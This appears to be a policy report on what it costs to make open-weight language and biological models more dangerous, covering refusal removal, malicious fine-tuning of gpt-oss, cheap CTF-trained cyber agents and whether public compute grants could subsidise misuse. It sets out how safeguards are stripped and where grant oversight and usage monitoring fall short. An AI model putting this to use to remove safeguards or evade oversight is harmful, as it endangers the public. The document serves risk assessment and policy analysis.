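Low scores don't prove that a model is safe either. Black and colleagues note that a failed design matters much less to a misuser than to someone developing a medicine. A model that usually produces nonsense but occasionally suggests something new and workable could be more dangerous than one with better average scores. Neither Evo 2 study had the model generate viral sequences, which may be the more worrying use. According to the *Tamper resistance* essay, researchers had already used Evo 2 to design a virus that infects bacteria, and it outperformed an existing one when they made it in a laboratory.

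Using knowledge in a laboratory is a further step. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use language models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Few people in either group completed the whole sequence, and access to the models made no statistically significant difference to how many did. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

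The trial used general language models that are now more than a year old, and it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a restored biological foundation model. It does suggest that a novice who spent $50 or even $6,000 restoring a model's knowledge would still face most of the difficulty.

### Access to data

The compute figures assume that the training data is already available, but for language models, obtaining it may cost more than the compute. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on a harmless stand-in for hazardous text that other researchers had prepared. Making that text, similar sets on other subjects and the test questions cost more than $200,000, about 4,000 times the $50 for the training run. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training text could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time from a misuser. They expect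 truly hazardous text to be even harder to assemble, but they say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such text relates to its effect on the model.

The situation is nearly the reverse for protein and genome models, because scientists have published most of the relevant sequences. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left out the cost of finding them. Sorting and preparing the data still takes some skill, but the *Tamper resistance* essay argues that AI agents that can do this work will gradually lower that barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters misusers but doesn't block them when the data is public and the weights are open.

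One response is to restrict access to the data as well as filtering it out of training sets. Maiwald and colleagues find some support for this in their results. At 650 million parameters, filtering mostly affected performance on the virus families it removed, which suggests that training on the remaining families didn't make up for the missing ones. If a misuser couldn't get data on a family, more compute might not compensate for the missing data. They connect this to a proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues to control access to the most sensitive pathogen data.

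Other results suggest that such controls would have to be broad. Wei and colleagues' $3 experiment worked because data on related species could replace data on the missing one, so restricting a single species would achieve little. The protein models could also recover some ability from data that the filter did not remove. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one stayed behind.

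Nobody can withdraw sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded, just as a developer can't withdraw published weights. So controls would probably work best on data that doesn't exist yet or that few people hold, such as new measurements of how mutations change a virus's behaviour.

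## What it costs to train hazardous skills

A model that is willing to help with a cyberattack and knows the relevant facts can still fail to carry one out, because it also has to notice when a step goes wrong and try something else. Training this kind of skill probably takes more compute than any other harmful change to an open-weight model, so it is the main test of the large-training argument.

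### Why practice costs more than facts

Removing refusals may take only a few million tokens of existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training text by attempting tasks, and many attempts fail. If a model with 70 billion parameters makes 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and each attempt runs to 50,000 tokens, it generates 5 billion tokens. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the run takes 2,800 exaFLOP. At 34% utilisation and $4 per H100-hour, as before, it would cost about $9,300, more than 600 times as much as the harmless $14 fine-tuning job priced earlier. The actual cost would probably be higher, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text.

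RL also works only if the model succeeds some of the time. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, each success takes 50 million tokens at the length assumed above. A model that never solves the task gets no reward, so more compute doesn't help. Developers can partly solve this by starting with easier tasks or by first training the model to imitate a stronger one.

Each task also needs a working environment, such as a computer with a known flaw, and an automatic way to tell whether the model has succeeded. Cybersecurity researchers often use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, competition exercises in which the player exploits or analyses a system to find a hidden string of text called the flag. Finding the right flag proves success, so scoring takes almost no compute.

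In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned a public university archive into 658 practice environments. Setting one up by hand could take an experienced person an hour, so the whole set could have taken 658 hours, or about $66,000 at $100 an hour. They had a language model write the set-up files instead, which took minutes, and 98% of the environments passed repeated checks.

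*CyberForge* (2026) describes a way to produce new cybersecurity practice tasks by having a model plant flaws in existing software. At least part of that work ran on two H100s, which would cost $8 an hour at the usual rate. These tasks are therefore getting much cheaper to produce, at least for short, self-contained problems. Realistic company networks are harder to produce automatically, and experts still build the ones governments use for testing.

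Biology has no automatic check of success like the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise. A computer can grade a written answer about a laboratory procedure, but testing whether the procedure works requires an experiment, and reinforcement learning would need a great many of them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough published test of what such training could achieve. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers used malicious fine-tuning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

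OpenAI's researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (RL) and the ability to collect relevant data. The adversary had a high compute budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours", but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own RL methods, which are probably better than those available to most adversaries.

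They first used RL to stop the model from refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability on tests such as a hard science exam. They used this version as the baseline for measuring what further training added.

The biology training covered expert material and the use of a web browser. The model's scores rose substantially on many tests, with the largest visible change on long written questions about making biological threats. The released model scored about zero on these questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Much of that increase must come from the model no longer refusing.

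The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created extra training data to address this weakness. They wrote a new test from 52 procedures, not available online, that scientists had used themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% on this test, which no model reached.

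OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on an internal test of practical know-how and scored lower on the other internal biology tests. In the model card, however, o3 scored higher on the know-how test too. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released one, which may explain the difference.

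SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. That weakens the large-training argument, because removing refusals takes little compute and anyone can connect a model to a browser, although training it to search well takes more work. The result doesn't show that a seven-figure budget produced a large amount of new biological skill.

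### Why the cyber training added so little

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 CTF challenges, from high-school to university level, and held back a harder professional set for testing. After fine-tuning, the model scored slightly higher on the professional set, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the model card, it scored three percentage points below o3.

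They also tested the models in five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that hints allowed some successes, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused in these tests, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing added little because the fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model had already had extensive training in these general skills, so a little more practice on security problems did not change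 much.

Other approaches, including training the model to imitate a more capable one, added no more than four percentage points. Giving the model more attempts could in principle help more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but on a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

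RL might also struggle on the cyber ranges, where the models had no unaided successes to reward. Easier versions of the same scenarios might have produced some successes, but OpenAI trained on CTF challenges, not on the ranges.

### What the seven figures mean

The seven-figure budget is what OpenAI assumed an adversary could spend. OpenAI has not published the cost of its own experiment. Three outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the evaluation organisation METR, made 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. In response to one recommendation, it clarified its assumptions about adversaries with few resources but left estimates of their costs for later work.

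A rough calculation suggests that compute did not limit the cyber training. At $4 per H100-hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours. Because gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, that is enough for RL on about 7 trillion tokens at 34% utilisation. If each attempt took 100,000 tokens, the model could make about 280,000 attempts at each of the 264 challenges. Training would be slower in practice because generating text is slow and GPUs sit idle while tools run, but even at a hundredth of that speed, the budget would cover about 2,800 attempts per challenge.

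So OpenAI either spent far less than $1 million on the cyber run or had the model repeat the same few challenges thousands of times. Either way, more varied tasks would probably have helped more than extra GPU-hours. Wallace and colleagues say their data was fairly small and incomplete, with good coverage of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

They list other reasons they might have underestimated the worst case. Their agents used simple software around the model, and more elaborate systems that divide work among several agents have done better elsewhere. They also didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. But gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology data, which suggests restoring the documents might not bring quick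 gains. Noise in the harder cyber tests could also have hidden an improvement of several points.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model. Outside review reduces that concern but doesn't remove it. A negative result from August 2025 is weak evidence about later models with better general skills, which might benefit more from practice on attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued.

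### What small budgets can do

Other researchers have improved cyber agents with very little compute. An agent is a language model with tools and software that let it act, see the result and act again. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 8 H100-hours, which cost less than $36 at the price they used. They started with an open-weight, 32-billion-parameter model that solved 58% of a set of high-school CTF challenges on a single attempt. They raised performance to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

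The largest gain came from letting the model try again with advice it had written after its earlier failures, without any change to its weights. The comparison favors the improved agent, which could make up to 15 attempts while the baseline had only one. The test also covered just 36 challenges. It shows that a misuser can get better results from a model for the price of a meal, but it provides little evidence about professional attacks.

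Wei, Stroebl and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own solutions to 33 practice challenges. Collecting the solutions, fine-tuning the model and testing it took 7.1 H100-hours, or $28 at $4 an hour. The fine-tuned model consistently beat the original on new challenges from the same competition. Training it for longer made its solutions less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

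They distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and live targets that keep track of failed attempts. An attacker can analyse a copy of a program as many times as necessary, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Retrying takes little compute and is effective against the first kind of target, but it may be useless against the second, where the model has to be skilled before it starts. Advance training could therefore matter more for live targets than the overall results suggest.

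Zhuo and colleagues' fine-tuning was similarly cheap. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on 486 solutions, which raised scores by as much as 9.9 percentage points across three sets of CTF challenges. The best model solved 31.9% of the challenges on its first attempt. Judging by the lengths of the training examples, the training used at most about 32 million tokens, which for the largest model would take about 5 H100-hours and cost $20. This estimate excludes the thousands of attempts other models made to produce the solutions. Those attempts solved only 274 of the 658 challenges.

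Results from 2026 show larger gains on narrower tasks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained to gain administrator rights on a Linux computer, a common step in an attack. Training it to imitate a stronger model raised its success rate from 41% to 79%, and RL raised it to 93%. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger closed model, solved every task, but the small model did better when both were limited to five rounds.

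The small model's skill did not extend far beyond its training tasks. The test had 12 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The model succeeded every time on the ten scenarios that resembled those tasks and on one that it could already solve. Its total score implies that it succeeded only twice on the remaining scenario, which Claude solved every time.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) finds the same pattern across a wider set of studies. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In one study the survey covers, LoRA training on 1,000 worked examples more than doubled a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a set of penetration-testing tasks, to 73%. The survey concludes that small specialist models can match much larger general ones at a much lower running cost, and that RL with automatic scoring gives the largest gains.

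These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's partly because the models started with different abilities. The small models had large, specific weaknesses that practice could correct, while gpt-oss already had most of the general skills that the CTF challenges could teach. OpenAI also tested its model on harder problems than the ones it had trained on. Training with little compute can apparently turn a weak model into a competent specialist, but there is much less evidence that it can make an already strong model better than the best open-weight model.

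### Paying to run the model instead

A misuser with a limited budget may get more from running a good model for longer than from training one. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) tests a system of parallel agents based on open-weight models on 869 cases that call for a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The system's two versions produced about 19 and 9 exploits of the intended flaw per $1,000, or roughly $50 to $120 per exploit. GPT-5.5, the strongest closed system in the comparison, produced about 4 per $1,000.

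The dollar figures cover model usage at the providers' prices and exclude development work. The figures for rival systems come from public reports, so differences in testing may account for some of the gap. A low price per success doesn't mean a system can solve the hardest cases.

More spending doesn't always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents' results with what they would have achieved if each attempt had stopped at $0.80. On Cybench, a standard set of CTF challenges, larger budgets raised success rates, though by very different amounts for different models. The extra money mostly gave agents more time to explore and more chances to recover from mistakes. In a separate test of defensive work, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. Although this was only one test, it is a reason not to assume that free compute helps attackers and defenders equally.

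The distinction between training and running a model matters for a public programme. A rule that covered only training runs would miss an applicant who used a grant to make thousands of attempts without ever changing a model's weights.

### Training that is not cheap

Teaching a broad skill to a large model costs far more than these experiments did. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the RL and related training for R1, its open-weight reasoning model, took about 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The $4 rate used elsewhere here would bring it to nearly $600,000. Neither figure includes the base model, which DeepSeek said had cost about $5.6 million in compute.

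OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $8.4 million at $4 per H100-hour. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took a little over a tenth as many hours. OpenAI gives no separate figure for the reinforcement learning stage.

Large biological foundation models cost similar amounts to train. Evo 2's developers trained its 40-billion-parameter version on about 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA. By the usual formula, that took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or $7.4 million of H100 time. The company EvolutionaryScale reported using just over 10^24 operations to train the largest version of its protein model ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters. That would cost about $3.5 million.

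The table compares these amounts with those from the smaller experiments. An asterisk marks a figure calculated for this report, assuming $4 per GPU-hour and, where necessary, 34% utilisation.

| Training | GPU-hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber agent, 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning only (Zhuo and colleagues) | At most about 5* (H100) | $20* |
| Cyber agent, 32 billion parameters, learning from its own successes (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues) | 7.1 (H100) | $28* |
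| RL and related training for DeepSeek R1 | 147,000 (H800) | $294,000 at $2 an hour |
| Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | Not published | Not published; the assumed adversary has seven figures |
| Pretraining the largest ESM3 | 880,000* (H100) | $3.5 million* |
| Pretraining the largest Evo 2 | 1.8 million* (H100) | $7.4 million* |
| Training gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.1 million (H100) | $8.4 million* |

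The lower rows show the cost of creating a capability for the first time, which the developer has already paid. Few people could pay such sums without help, but this doesn't support the large-training argument, because someone who wants to misuse Evo 2 can download it for free. The experiments that fine-tuned it on the viral data it was missing cost between $3 and $116.

An adversary would have to pay the full cost of training only if no published model came close to providing what they needed. That could happen if developers kept their most capable biological models private, as EvolutionaryScale did with the largest ESM3. Training a comparable model would cost millions, and nobody has shown that such a model would make a biological weapon much easier to produce.

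### Skills that come with the download

Developers increasingly release models that already have hazardous cybersecurity skills. They have good commercial reasons to train these skills, because the same skills help programmers find and fix flaws, and because most of what makes a model good at long programming tasks also makes it better at long cyberattacks.

The clearest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested in July 2026 on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The institutes did not fine-tune the model to be more dangerous, and its safeguards did not prevent the attack, so a misuser might not need to remove its refusals for this purpose.

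Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, actions that would normally raise an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had made sure the attack could be completed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it access.

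This is a considerable change from the gpt-oss experiment less than a year earlier, when no model completed a cyber range without hints and OpenAI's specialised training made no difference. The two sets of ranges are not directly comparable. Still, a misuser who spent a seven-figure sum fine-tuning gpt-oss in 2025 would probably have ended up with a model less capable of cyberattacks than the one Moonshot trained at its own expense.

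The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier UK AISI estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Progress between open models can be even faster. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June 2026, reached step 11 of the same attack on average, six steps fewer than Kimi K3. A misuser who waits a few months may therefore be able to download a free model with skills that would be expensive to train today.

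The skill is free to download, but running the model costs money. At 16-bit precision, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 70 H100s, which cost $280 an hour at the usual rate. Lower precision could reduce that to a quarter or less. At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Each attempt in the test could use up to 100 million tokens, so at an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens from a hosting company, the 22 attempts would cost up to $2,200.

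### What an adversary's own training could still add

Kimi K3 is well short of the best closed models, so there is room for improvement. On ExploitBench, a test that starts from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%. It never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. (The institutes had switched off the US models' external safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results.)

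A group that could close this gap by fine-tuning Kimi K3 would have something that nobody can currently download. Nobody has published evidence that this can be done for less than a major developer spends on its own training. OpenAI's failure to lift gpt-oss above o3 is a reason for doubt, though OpenAI had only 264 practice challenges. The Decoder suggests a reason it might work with Kimi K3. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, which would contain few advanced attacks because Anthropic blocks such requests. If that is true, Kimi K3 might be weak at exploits mainly for lack of practice, and targeted training could help it a lot. The accusation is unproven, and the gap has other possible explanations.

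Training could also make a model more reliable, which would be especially useful for attacks on live networks. Raising the success rate from one in ten to seven in ten, the rate the best closed model achieved on "The Last Ones", could be more valuable than it appears. It would probably require practice on many realistic networks, which someone would have to build.

Narrow skills are the easiest to add, as the 4-billion-parameter model shows. A small model that performs one step well can run on a consumer GPU, so there is no hosting company that might notice how it is used. Training such a model seems to need little compute, so free GPU-hours would make little difference.

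A large private training run would mostly give an adversary a head start, perhaps of a few months, over the next open release. In cybersecurity that lead can be valuable, because defenders use those months to find and repair the same flaws. UK AISI, as quoted by The Decoder, warns that open models with growing cyber skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A subsidy for private training could bring forward part of that risk, but only for a group that already had the engineers and practice environments to use it.

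Waiting may work less well in biology, because developers have little commercial reason to train models in the specific skills a weapon requires, and several deliberately leave out the relevant data. An adversary might have to do that training itself. But the main weakness left after OpenAI's training was practical laboratory judgement, and teaching that would take expert data or experimental results, which more compute would not provide.

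## What a public compute allocation would add

Several governments give researchers and companies free time on public supercomputers, and even the smaller grants would provide enough compute for most of the model changes whose costs have been estimated so far. Whether that matters for misuse depends on what applicants must do to get a grant and what compute they could rent instead.

### The size of the grants

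The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. AIRR's entry route, Gateway, gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder. A project that has used over 90% of its allocation can ask for 50% more. A larger scheme, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, which closed in December 2025, offered 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours over six months for scientific research.

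The European Union shares its supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which also runs AI Factories, centres that combine computing time with expert support. The centres offer companies three kinds of grant: Playground (5,000 GPU-hours), Fast Lane (10,000 to 50,000) and Large Scale (50,000 to 2.4 million), according to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a Czech presentation for prospective users. Some sites have Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, others have older A100s, and LUMI in Finland has AMD processors.

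The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has operated as a pilot, which offers capped start-up grants in return for a short project description (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). The pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests for full grants in 2024, though supply must limit them in practice. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) puts one company's entire contribution at a million H100-hours, which at $4 an hour is worth $4 million, shared across the whole programme. These terms may soon change, because Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a commercial guide for grant applicants, reports a $35 million award to make the programme permanent.

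The table values each grant at $4 per GPU-hour, whatever the chip.

| Grant | GPU-hours | Longest period | Value | Review | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | $20,000 | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days |
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | $40,000 | Light-touch review by staff | About a month |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 3 months | $40,000–200,000 | Technical feasibility | 4 working days |
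| UK AI for Science (closed) | 200,000–1,000,000 | 6 months | $0.8–4 million | Independent panel | Not stated |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000–2,400,000 | 12 months | $0.2–9.6 million | Panel judging innovation and impact | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| NAIRR start-up | Capped | 3 months | Depends on the cap | Fast-track | Within 2 weeks |
| NAIRR full grant | No set limit in 2024 | Not stated | Varies | Two or more peer reviewers | Monthly rounds |

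### Which changes fit inside a grant

Three prices given earlier cover most of the range of harmful changes. Restoring filtered knowledge to a protein model cost up to about $80, and removing refusals from a trillion-parameter model reportedly cost under $500. For its worst case, OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget, which means at least $1 million.

| Change | H100-hours | Small grant (5,000) | Medium grant (50,000) | Largest grant (2.4 million) |
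|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recovery, $80 | 20 | Fits 250 times | Fits 2,500 times | Fits 120,000 times |
| Refusal removal, $500 | 125 | Fits 40 times | Fits 400 times | Fits 19,200 times |
| Large training run, $1 million | 250,000 | Covers 2% | Covers 20% | Fits 9 times |

The grants provide less compute if they are used on A100s, whose peak speed is about a third of an H100's. A small grant would then equal about 1,600 H100-hours and the largest about 760,000. Any grant would still easily cover the two cheap changes, but only the largest would cover the million-dollar run.

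A misuser could in theory combine small grants, because UKRI sets no limit on how many applications one researcher can make. Reaching 250,000 hours would take 25 Gateway grants, or 17 with the top-up. But each project has to stand on its own, so the misuser would need many plausible projects. They would also need a lot of luck, because UKRI allocates scarce time partly at random and gives priority to new users.

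A subsidy matters more for costs between these examples. It probably starts to change who can pay at around $10,000 and clearly does by $100,000. The Fast Lane grant covers most of that range. It would pay for the illustrative $9,300 reinforcement learning run from the previous section, or for restoring knowledge to a 100-billion-parameter model, even at the highest extrapolated price of $24,000. It is also among the quickest grants to get. EuroHPC JU promises approval within four working days (*Fast Lane Access to AI factories*), and IT4Innovations lists technical feasibility as the only criterion.

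With the largest grants, a grantee could train a new model instead of changing an existing one. The EuroHPC maximum exceeds the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, provided the grant is for chips of that generation. The UK maximum exceeds the estimated 880,000 hours used to train the largest ESM3 protein model. Even a 5,000-hour Playground grant would be just enough to pretrain a protein model with 3 billion parameters. This makes Heim and Anderljung's worry about honest grantees more pressing, because a project could produce a hazardous biological model that nobody could previously download.

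### What the rules of use cover

Winning applicants must also accept the rules of the centre that runs the machine. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI limit use to the project described in the application. They forbid sending malicious software and using the system for illegal or immoral purposes, and they make users responsible for complying with export controls and national security law. The university can halt any program to protect its legitimate interests or other users' work, and can close an account that poses a security risk to third parties. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* also bans use outside the scope of the award and offences under the UK's computer misuse law.

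Rules vary between the European sites. CINECA (2024), the Italian consortium that hosts the Leonardo supercomputer, prohibits illegal activity and any use that the EU AI Act doesn't allow. The Act bans practices such as social scoring, but not removing a model's refusals. The Discoverer supercomputer in Bulgaria has the strictest of these policies. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) prohibits users from designing, developing or analysing weapons, deploying malware, or misrepresenting a project's purpose.

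None of these four documents mentions fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards or add hazardous knowledge. UKRI and EuroHPC attach their own conditions to awards, which may go further. Under the centres' rules alone, a researcher could openly propose to test how easily a model's refusals can be removed without breaking any explicit rule, whereas describing the same work as a customer-service chatbot would break several because the work wouldn't match the description. The rules therefore let a centre punish deception but give it no reason to look closely at hazardous work that an applicant describes honestly.

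### Why computing records reveal so little

Supercomputer staff can see how many GPUs a job uses, for how long, and how much data moves over the network, but none of this shows what a model is learning. The compute for a fine-tuning run depends on the number of parameters and tokens, so teaching a model to answer dangerous questions can leave the same record as teaching it to write letters in Welsh.

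Inspecting users' datasets would help distinguish a harmful job from a legitimate one, but operators rarely do it. According to Kolev, Discoverer's staff monitor usage, security events and network traffic but do not routinely inspect datasets. They can do so if the law or a contract requires it, or if they have a substantiated security concern, which a normal-looking 20-hour job wouldn't raise.

Automatic screening of usage records would also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 projects fine-tune models, one of them is malicious, and a screening tool wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to investigate about 50 harmless projects, and the tool might still miss the malicious one.

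The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models are a practical example of a compute threshold. Under the AI Act, companies that provide such models have to document them and meet other duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model takes on those duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, though this threshold is only indicative. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, the class for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 for the rest.

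For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training compute is about 700,000 H100-hours, or $2.8 million. A refusal removal that took 125 H100-hours would use about 1/5,600 of that, and even a million-dollar training run would fall well short of it. The substitute figure for the most capable models is about 2.75 million H100-hours at 34% utilisation, which is more than the largest EuroHPC grant. For other models it is about 27,500 H100-hours, or $110,000. A Fast Lane grant could cover that, but no published refusal removal or knowledge recovery has used close to that much compute.

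The Commission wrote this test to decide who has to document a model, so it reasonably leaves out small modifications. A grant programme that used it to screen for misuse would catch almost nothing. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. A threshold low enough to catch a 125-hour job would require the programme to review nearly every fine-tuning project, including thousands of ordinary ones, and would still miss a 20-hour job.

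### A grant compared with renting

Applying for a public compute grant is not worth the effort for a job that costs $500. The leader of a UK Gateway project needs an employment contract that outlasts the project. Every team member needs an official work email address that identifies them by name, and UKRI does not accept Gmail. The application must explain what is new about the project, what it will produce and how it supports government priorities. If UKRI approves the application and time is available, access begins about a month later. Users of the Bristol centre must then log in through an approved institution, normally their university, or through an account the centre provides.

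A public compute allocation would save $500, or five hours of a specialist's pay at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, and writing the application could easily take that long.

European grants are faster and require less of applicants. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a brief application, no competitive selection and access within two working days. Applicants must come from industry and an eligible country. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, users generally also commit to reporting on their work, acknowledging the grant in publications and contributing to public events. These duties are light for a start-up, but they leave a record that a criminal would want to avoid.

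Commercial clouds usually ask for a payment card and contact details, and the larger ones often limit how many GPUs a new customer can use. They seldom ask what the customer intends to train. The "Know Your Customer" checks described earlier were meant for far larger purchases, and the small decentralised marketplaces that worry Kembery may have even less information about their customers. Someone renting 125 hours can start the same day without explaining why.

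Commercial fine-tuning services train a customer's model on their own machines. They may know no more about the customer's identity than a cloud provider does, but they receive the training data and can screen it. The operators of a public supercomputer know who the user is and which project the work belongs to, but they don't normally look at the data. Simple GPU rental involves little check on either the user or the data, so a misuser with a few hundred dollars would probably choose it.

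A researcher who already has a grant of 10,000 GPU-hours could spend 20 of them (0.2%) on a hazardous side project without facing a new identity check or review. This is probably the most realistic way to misuse a small grant. It would break the rules on scope but be barely visible in the usage records. However, it would save the researcher only $80, which a working researcher could almost certainly find elsewhere.

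A larger job, such as a million-dollar training run, justifies a long application, but expert reviewers assess grants of that size. Reviewers for the UK's largest scheme considered the applicant's previous use of GPUs, the credibility of the research and whether it was responsible, according to the *AIRR compute opportunity* notice. A misuser would need a real research record and a convincing cover story, and would then have to run the hazardous work for weeks under the name of a known institution.

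Fast Lane grants fall between these two cases. They are worth up to $200,000, more than most small groups could spend on rented GPUs, and they involve much less review than the largest grants. A small company with some supercomputing experience and a plausible product could qualify.

The UK's subsidy rules make this harder for businesses, for reasons unrelated to security. Free compute can cover at most 70% of a small company's costs for a feasibility study or industrial research. If UKRI valued a full Gateway grant at $40,000, the company would have to show total costs of about $57,000 and fund $17,000 itself. That would put off some applicants who only wanted free GPU-hours. Academic applicants don't have to contribute.

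### Running a large model

Everything above concerns changing a model. Running it afterwards also takes compute, and with the largest models it can take more than changing them did. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, fills 70 H100s at 16-bit precision. Just keeping it loaded would use up a Playground grant in three days, a Gateway grant in six and the largest Fast Lane grant in about a month. Storing the parameters at 4-bit precision would make each grant last roughly four times as long.

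Few people need to run such a model alone. Hosting companies share one loaded copy among many customers and charge by the token, which makes occasional use far cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the cost of this kind of use for two open-weight models released before Kimi K3. An attempt at the simulated company network "The Last Ones", with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same attempt cost roughly $85 with two older closed models of similar ability. Renting 70 H100s for ten minutes would also cost $46.

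The institute also compared prices on short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for a similar closed model. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for its closed counterpart. These averages cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so harder tasks would probably cost more. Real costs may also differ because the figures use the developers' advertised prices, while the institute ran the open models through other providers. The prices are per attempt, and $46 didn't buy a successful break-in in the simulated attack, where GLM-5.2 completed only about a third of the steps on average.

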